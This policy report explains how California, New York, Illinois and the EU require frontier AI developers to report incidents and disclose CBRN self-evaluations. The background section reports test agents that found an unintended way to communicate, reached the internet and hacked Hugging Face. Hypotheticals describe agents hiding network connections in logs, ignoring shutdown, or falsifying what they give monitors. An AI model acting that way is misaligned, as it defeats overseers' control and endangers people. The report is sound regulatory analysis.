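# Mandatory incident reporting and interim disclosure of CBRN self-evaluations by frontier AI developers

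## Background: what developers know and what governments ask them to report

In artificial intelligence, mandatory incident reporting means that companies training the most capable models must by law tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. A newer and much less settled duty concerns the tests these companies run on their own models, particularly tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident reporting requirements for these companies, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its own rules, while Congress has bills but has not yet enacted any.

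### Frontier models and their developers

Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which developers the rules cover. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need just under four months to do that much arithmetic. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so the duties can apply before a finished model exists. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

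New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, uses the same definitions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Obernolte.

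Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A rule based on it is easy to apply because a company can calculate its total before training begins, but a smaller model could in principle be just as harmful. California's legislators acknowledged this in their findings, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027.

Both state laws build on the concept of catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must happen in one of the ways the laws list, such as through expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the texts define differently. In California and New York, theft of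 a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas in the summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), theft alone is enough. The EU's term is "serious incident", which covers a different list of events.

### Why the company usually knows first

Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, mostly because they hold the weights, run the servers and keep the logs of what users ask and what the models do. They also have each model for some time before the public does. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In his example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies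 of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider could have inspected the research model beforehand, because only OpenAI had it.

Misuse is just as hard to see from outside the company. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions Anthropic's statement that it had found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Apart from the people making the attempts, presumably only Anthropic could have noticed them, and the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

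Governments can sometimes learn of an incident without the developer reporting it. The victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does, and an employee may go to the authorities. But for CBRN risk in particular, the early signs are conversations and test results, which are stored on the developer's own machines.

### Four things a developer might report

Debates about reporting often run together matters that differ in what sets off the duty. The examples here are invented.

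The clearest case is harm that has already happened. For example, a man with no training in chemistry might follow a model's guidance, produce a toxic gas and release it in an office building, seriously injuring sixty people. The victims and the date would be known, but it may take months to establish how far the model contributed.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a user takes a forbidden question about growing a pathogen and splits it into dozens of harmless-looking ones. The model answers them for a week before an analyst at the company notices the pattern and closes the account. Nobody has fallen ill, but there is no way to tell how much further the user would have got. A legislator who wants such cases reported has to define how close to harm an event must come to count.

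A developer can find a dangerous capability in testing without any incident having occurred. For example, weeks before a planned release, a company's biologists might find that the new model reliably corrects mistakes in a laboratory procedure relevant to toxins, where every earlier model failed. The company would then know what the model can do before any member of the public had used it.

A periodic risk assessment is due on a fixed schedule. Every three months, for example, a developer might send officials a summary of whether a model used only by its own staff could help an insider plan a radiological attack, and of the precautions in place. The developer may well have no changes to report. California and New York already ask large frontier developers for summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every quarter.

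These categories can overlap. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, so an exercise meant to measure a capability produced an incident. People also disagree about which of these matters developers should be legally required to report. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice to an authority after a defined event. It argues that near misses and early warnings are generally better suited to voluntary channels, because a broad mandate would overwhelm officials with weak signals and make companies warier of sharing. The Forum already runs such a channel for its members, which covers CBRN capabilities among other subjects. Those members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would be subject to the wider duty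 and so have an interest in opposing it, though that does not make the argument wrong. Some members of Congress want a broader requirement. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of June 25, 2026, that would require developers to report the dangerous capabilities themselves.

### Self-evaluation and uplift

A self-evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous capabilities that its own developer runs or commissions. These tests often measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what that person could do without it. In a hypothetical trial using a harmless stand-in for the real task, 14 of 40 volunteers with the model and the internet succeed (35%), compared with 8 of 40 with only the internet (20%). The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the second group also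 had last year's model and 12 of them succeeded, the uplift would be 5 points, even though the new model had not changed.

So an uplift figure means little without knowing what it is compared with. The state laws set their own comparison by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). Under a literal reading, a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an older chatbot also gives it.

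A developer controls its own tests. It can usually test more deeply than an outside evaluator, using unreleased versions, versions without safeguards and as much computing time as it will pay for. But it also chooses the tasks, the pass mark and what to publish, and its product launch depends on the result. An outside evaluator has less at stake in the launch but depends on the company for access and time. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. If a contractor tests what the developer asks and hands over the results in private, the work is still part of a self-evaluation, even if the report carries the contractor's name.

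Outsiders also lack an agreed method for evaluating CBRN capability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to a proposed federal framework, which it said left the US government to develop methods later with the firms being evaluated. This gap is the reason for proposals of interim disclosure, which would require companies to hand over their existing self-evaluation results until official testing standards or outside evaluators are in place.

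### Three devices called safe harbours

Developers who face these duties often ask in return for a safe harbour, a term that covers three legal devices with quite different functions.

A liability safe harbour shields a developer from lawsuits or penalties if it meets stated conditions. A legislature might bar negligence claims against any developer that had passed an independent audit in the past year. The protection applies after harm has occurred, when someone seeks compensation or a fine.

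Substituted compliance treats a developer as meeting one law because it meets another. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard is treated as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could end up enforcing a duty to report to the federal government. New York's law has a similar provision.

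Report protection limits how the contents of an incident report may be used against the company that filed it. The argument for it is that people write more candidly when candour is less likely to harm them. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum expects voluntary sharing to dwindle if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. California and New York offer a weaker, related protection by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or a rival cannot get them by request. Officials may still act on the reports, and New York's office must consider passing them to the state attorney general, who can sue.

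Legal protection for outside researchers is a separate matter. Someone who probes a public model for weaknesses may breach its terms of use or risk a claim under computer-crime law. A safe harbour protects the researcher, often from legal action by the developer.

### Who receives the reports

In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

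New York gave the job to a new office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, was announced only on September 21. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. An office this new may struggle to make much use of the reports it receives. The Frontier Model Forum is an interested party, but its warning that being able to receive reports does not mean being able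 to act on them seems apt here.

For the EU, reports of serious incidents go to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission.

At the federal level, the natural recipient of incident reports is the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. These agreements are voluntary and cover testing. Lawmakers have not agreed on who in the department should receive incident reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) names the Secretary of Commerce. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 gave the task to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would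 create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to do it.

The choice matters more because of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology worries that if Congress removes the state laws before the federal system can function, there may be no working regime for a while. That has not happened yet. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

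### Timeline

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers the final version of the RAISE Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports the introduction of the FRONTIER Act.

- July 2023: AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
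- May 2024: AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- June 2024: The EU enacts its AI Act.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- August 2025: Signatories start to come under the EU code of practice.
- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 27, 2026: Governor Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act.
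- July 23, 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- August 2026: Scheduled start of EU enforcement for frontier models.
- December 2026: Last month for large developers to register in New York before the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

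## Reporting only grave events: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of the events that developers must report. California's legislature wrote it in SB 53, and the New York and Illinois legislatures adopted it in 2026. The Illinois bill, SB 315, became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The definition lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophe has happened.

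New York's legislature first passed a much broader reporting requirement. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the older text, which covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. Examples included a model acting without a user's request, unauthorized access to its weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls and any "unauthorized use". Governor Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. The rewrite, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article and adopted California's definition. Summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 can therefore describe a duty that New York no longer imposes.

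### What counts as a critical safety incident

Theft of a model's weights, unauthorized access to them and tampering with them count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The injury need not be serious, and one victim seems to be enough. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not owe any of the three states an incident report until someone was hurt or killed as a result. Even then, the developer would have to trace the harm to a stolen copy running on machines it cannot monitor.

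The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, uses a wider definition. Theft of model weights that leads only to property damage also counts, and the model need not be a frontier model. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not add to what a company must report.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, but the threshold is very high. The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a fall in share prices does not count as damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". So if a criminal gang closely directed a model through an attack that did $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

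Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but none of the three legislatures defined loss of control. An agent that ignores a shutdown command and keeps operating factory machinery, injuring a worker, would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether a developer has lost control when a user tricks a model into giving forbidden answers.

Deception by the model is the only reportable event that does not require a victim. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count. A coding agent that edits its own logs to hide a forbidden network connection might qualify, but one that made the connection openly would probably not, however dangerous the result.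 The developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk has "materially increased", and the laws give no measure for it. Deception was the only category that could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which caused no known injuries.

For CBRN risk, the definition leaves out nearly everything that happens before an attack. The background section's hypothetical case, in which a man made a toxic gas with a model's guidance and seriously injured sixty people, would qualify as long as the model gave expert-level help and the information was not already public in similar form. If he had injured forty people and caused little property damage, the case would probably not qualify. A company also doesn't have to report that a user spent a week extracting advice on growing a pathogen, or that it discovered its new model can give such advice.

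The 24-hour rule for emergencies does not clearly fill this gap. In all three states it applies when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this wording requires that a critical safety incident has already occurred. If a developer learned on Tuesday that a user planned to release a toxin on Wednesday, and nobody had yet been harmed, these laws would not clearly require it to tell anyone.

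### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The laws differ more in their procedures than in their definitions. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Illinois gives them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

New York also allows 72 hours, but the period has two possible starting points. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a period that began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. That would have let a company delay its deadline by taking longer to reach a conclusion. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), kept that starting point and added Illinois's test of reasonable belief. The legislature did not specify which applies if they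 fall on different days, though a cautious company would use the earlier one.

Suppose an engineer finds good evidence on March 1 that a model has been falsifying the information it gives its monitors, and an internal review confirms it on March 10. The Illinois report is due on March 4. New York's is due the same day on the cautious reading of its law, or on March 13 if the company can wait for its own determination. California's is due on March 16 or March 25, depending on which date counts as the discovery. In practice, a company operating in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

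| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer whose model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; academic research at accredited New York colleges is exempt | Every frontier developer |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
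| Deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Contents | Date; why the event qualifies; short, plain description; whether it involved internal use | Same | Same on the reporting form; the clause on the developer's own duty omits internal use |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
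| Public access | Exempt from records requests; anonymized annual report from January 2027 | Exempt; anonymized annual report from January 2028 | Exempt; anonymized annual report by January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

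A report can be very short. The developer need not attach logs, explain the cause, estimate how many people the incident affected or describe what it has done since. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. These light requirements make a 72-hour deadline realistic, since few companies understand a complicated failure in three days. But the state may never receive the full explanation unless officials ask for it.

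Illinois is the only state where the report goes straight to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can sue over a failure to report. In New York, DIGIT decides whether to pass a report on. The Illinois arrangement saves time, but it may encourage companies to have their lawyers write the reports.

The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, and far less for the biggest companies. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE bill would have allowed up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers, such as a well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before it had much revenue, have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty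 if they ignore it.

### New York's RAISE Portal

For now, DIGIT's portal is mainly a register of companies. A large frontier developer must give its names, its addresses in the state and three contact people. If it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change materially, and pay a share of the system's running costs.

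The law also requires DIGIT to give the public a way to report incidents. DIGIT must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Department of Financial Services as saying that the public can report incidents once the law is in effect. The article adds that the portal is behind a login and that the state has not said which companies have registered.

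Reports from company employees may turn out to be more useful. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, Article 44-B of New York's General Business Law, which contains the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section of its own. But Attorney General Letitia James has invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026). EconoTimes reported that her new enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November. An employee's tip is one of the few ways the unit could learn of an incident that a company had not disclosed.

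New York's officials may also share the reports they receive with other governments, and shared reports stay exempt from New York's records law. Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential reports between states. This would matter most to states without a reporting law, since a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois will often have to file in all three anyway.

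### The case for a narrow duty

Supporters of these laws usually defend the whole package and rarely the narrow definition by itself, so the case for the definition has to be pieced together from their broader arguments.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators credited a working group on frontier models, which the governor had convened, with "sound principles for policy", and called for targeted interventions that balance the technology's benefits against its risks. They wanted reporting to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A death or an injury suits that aim fairly well, because companies and courts can usually establish that one has happened. A rule triggered by "signs of danger" would leave each company to decide what a sign was, and the most careful companies would probably look the worst because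 they reported the most.

A broader rule, such as New York's abandoned definition, could produce the flood of weak signals that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Popular AI services have hundreds of millions of users, and people constantly break the terms of use. Even if a tiny fraction of those breaches suggested a risk of critical harm, companies worried about fines would have reason to report doubtful cases in bulk. An office as small as DIGIT probably could not have picked out the report that mattered.

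A narrow reporting duty also leaves engineering decisions to the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. Drawing on the California working group, they propose letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving officials the means to check it. On this view, incident reports provide evidence for later laws, so a reporting duty need not come with rules on how to build a model. New York may go further, since Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", as Spangler reported.

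The best argument for the narrow duty may be that it can pass. Three states enacted it within about ten months, while Congress has enacted no such duty, narrow or wide. The New York sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken their bill. Gounardes still called the result "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Because he had also sponsored the wider version, his praise is better evidence of what could pass than of what he preferred.

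Most of the industry had come to accept such laws by the time Illinois considered SB 315. The Center Square reported that industry leaders broadly supported the bill and that its House sponsor, Rep. Daniel Didech, described it as nearly the same as the California and New York measures. A common definition saves companies money because they can train their staff once. Senator Edly-Allen, another sponsor, spoke of "clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. When he signed the bill, Governor JB Pritzker promised "thoughtful guardrails" that would benefit both industry and the public, the Daily Herald reported. But industry support is weak evidence that a law works, because companies have little reason to oppose a duty they expect will almost never apply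 to them.

The argument from clarity is only partly right. Injuries are easy to recognize, but "loss of control" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" are hard to judge. The deception category, which is the most likely to apply before anyone gets hurt, depends entirely on judgments of this kind.

### Do the laws require enough?

One objection is that these laws set no standard of safety. A developer that reports a terrible incident on time faces no penalty under the reporting provisions, however careless it was. Defenders can reply that large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and that the attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a company that promised in it to investigate every theft of model weights would have to do so.

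The promises in a company's framework do constrain it, but the company writes them itself and can change them, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Illinois goes furthest in checking these promises. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the framework and disclosure requirements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act, so the auditor will assess how a company handles incidents mainly against what its framework promises.

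The more serious objection, to my mind at least as the laws now stand, is that they will produce very little information.

 

In their legislative findings, lawmakers in both California and New York wrote that prompt reporting would help the government if dangerous new capabilities emerged in frontier models. Yet a new capability is not a reportable incident in either state. Officials would learn of it through an incident report only after it had contributed to serious harm, or after a model had deceived its developer.

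Supporters reply that incident reports are only one source of information, because large developers must also publish risk summaries when they release a model and send officials summaries of the risks from internal use. They add that lawmakers can widen the definition once they know more. SB 53's findings anticipate further legislation, though for smaller companies and models behind the frontier.

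The second reply is stronger in New York and Illinois than in California, because the annual incident reports in those two states must include any changes to the law that officials recommend. DIGIT could therefore propose adding near misses as early as January 2028. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident. California's legislature can amend that definition at any time, but no agency is responsible for advising it when to do so.

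### California's first year

Only California has any experience of running such a system, and it is still settling the basics. Writing in November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues say that the state has yet to choose, as implementation begins, which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information. They add that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their criticism carries more weight because they are sympathetic to the law. Some of the people involved have since moved to organizations with a direct stake in it: one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

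The state is acquiring some expertise, but the public cannot yet judge the results. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual report until 2027, and that report will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. With so few frontier developers, the total may well be zero. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report serious events, or that the serious events of 2026 did not meet the definition. The office could make the figure more informative by also publishing how many submissions did not qualify and what kinds of events they described.

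## Reporting to a supervising regulator: the European Union

In the European Union, companies report incidents to the AI Office, which already supervises them. The office receives each company's safety framework and a report on each major model, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand more information than the company chooses to offer. The EU AI Act sets out the duty to report incidents in only a few lines, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

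### The duty and the definition

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, and "systemic risk" means the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Kodama and Chen explain that, in practice, the article binds every company with a model above the computing threshold on the EU market, unless the AI Office grants it a waiver.

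The article *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires these companies to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

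Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers any failure or other incident involving an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
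- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU reporting requirement covers far more than the US state laws do. Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's instructions for extracting a toxin and kills her business partner. In the EU, one death is enough to require a report, even if the model contributed only indirectly. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would not have to report it, because misuse of this kind is reportable only if it causes a catastrophe.

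But every item on the EU list is a harm that has already happened. If the woman had extracted the toxin and then decided not to use it, the company would probably have no serious incident to report. A company that discovers in testing that its new model can give such instructions would probably have none to report either, although the code of practice requires a separate report on each model's risks, including CBRN risks.

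### Models still under test

The definition suits products that people are already using. It also applies to Article 73 of the Act, which requires reports about "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) explained that reporting lets market surveillance authorities take timely corrective measures. A diagnostic tool that misses a patient's tumor fits this scheme well, because the product has malfunctioned and harmed someone, and its manufacturer can fix or withdraw it.

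A model in a laboratory fits much less well. Article 55 regulates models, while the definition refers to AI systems, the products that companies build around models. This difference may not matter much for an agent, which is a model connected to tools and so is presumably a system. More awkwardly, the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the Act's scope. Read literally, the exclusion could mean that a company need not report losing control of an unreleased model, even though it may have switched off the model's safeguards for testing.

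Other parts of the rules suggest that providers must also report incidents that occur during development. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and it would be odd if they had to assess those risks but not report one that materialized. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so the Code cannot settle the matter. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

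A company that has signed the Code would find it hard to justify not reporting a serious accident during testing, though a non-signatory has a better case.

### Deadlines and contents under the Code

The Code, not the Act, sets the number of days allowed for these reports, which depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
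| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The drafters presumably set a shorter deadline for reporting a breach than a death because officials can still contain a breach, while it takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes limits of two, ten and fifteen days for high-risk systems under Article 73, so the drafters seem to have adapted those limits and added the five-day tier.

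That tier covers more than the Act's definition. A thief who copies a model's weights has not yet injured anyone, and the theft may not count as "serious harm to property", because the owner still has the original. Signatories have promised to report such thefts, whereas the US state laws require a report only after an injury or death.

The period starts when the company knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, though the Code allows for delay in exceptional circumstances. In the poisoning case, suppose the victim dies on May 2 and the police show the company the killer's conversations with its chatbot on June 10. The first report is due on June 20. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so by July 18 and August 15. If it resolves the matter on September 1, its final report is due 60 days later,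 by October 31. The later deadlines therefore depend on when the incident counts as resolved, which the company will usually be the first to judge.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the company's response and anything the company recommends the authorities do. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including what users or others put into the model, what it produced and which safeguards failed. It must also include any related patterns the company has noticed since releasing the model, such as data on near misses. The company must state in the report what it does not yet know. A report to California can be far shorter.

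Signatories must start keeping records before an incident occurs. The drafters reasoned that the relevant information is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. Signatories must therefore monitor sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and tell users and business customers how to report problems. They must keep what they gather for at least five years. The Commission has published a template to make the reports more uniform, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

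### Signing the Code or going without

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers incidents. Kodama and Chen note that Meta declined to sign, and the list does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

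Signing the Code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has approved the Code as adequate for that purpose, and in its *General FAQ* it promises to focus its enforcement of signatories on whether they follow the Code. It also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put every measure in place. This is a weak form of substituted compliance, because following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Signatories may also withdraw at any time.

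A company that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, such as an analysis of the gaps between its measures and the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting and requires only that the company report "without undue delay". In theory the company could take three weeks to report a death and defend the delay, but it would have to explain in its gap analysis why it needed longer than the ten days in which signatories report.

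### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce any of this. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) noted in advance that the Commission could not demand information or access to models, or order recalls, until August 2, 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that began that day. The office can request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. It can also have a model taken off the market.

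The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far above the US states' maximum for a single violation. For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This delay matters less each month because companies often replace their best models.

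The office also has sources other than the companies. Gao describes a complaints tool for the public, a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen add that employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026.

Later legislation has not changed the reporting duty for frontier models. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

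### What a regulator gains by asking questions

The strongest argument for the EU's approach is that it lets the regulator ask follow-up questions. Nobody can write a form with the right questions for an incident nobody has foreseen, and a company's first report will be incomplete and probably carefully reviewed by its lawyers.

In October 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after incidents that summer. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had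 affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which no incident form would have covered.

The AI Office can also compare a company's risk assessment of a model with later incidents, which incident reports alone would not allow. If the company rated the risk of losing control of the model as low in its report on the model, and an incident report six months later describes a loss of control, officials can ask what the company's tests missed.

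The exact definition of an incident matters less because the office can request information even about an event that falls just outside Article 3(49), to check how the company manages risk. Its requests in October covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, which are broader subjects than any one incident. But officials can only ask about events they have heard of.

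### Unclear terms, self-investigation and unshared lessons

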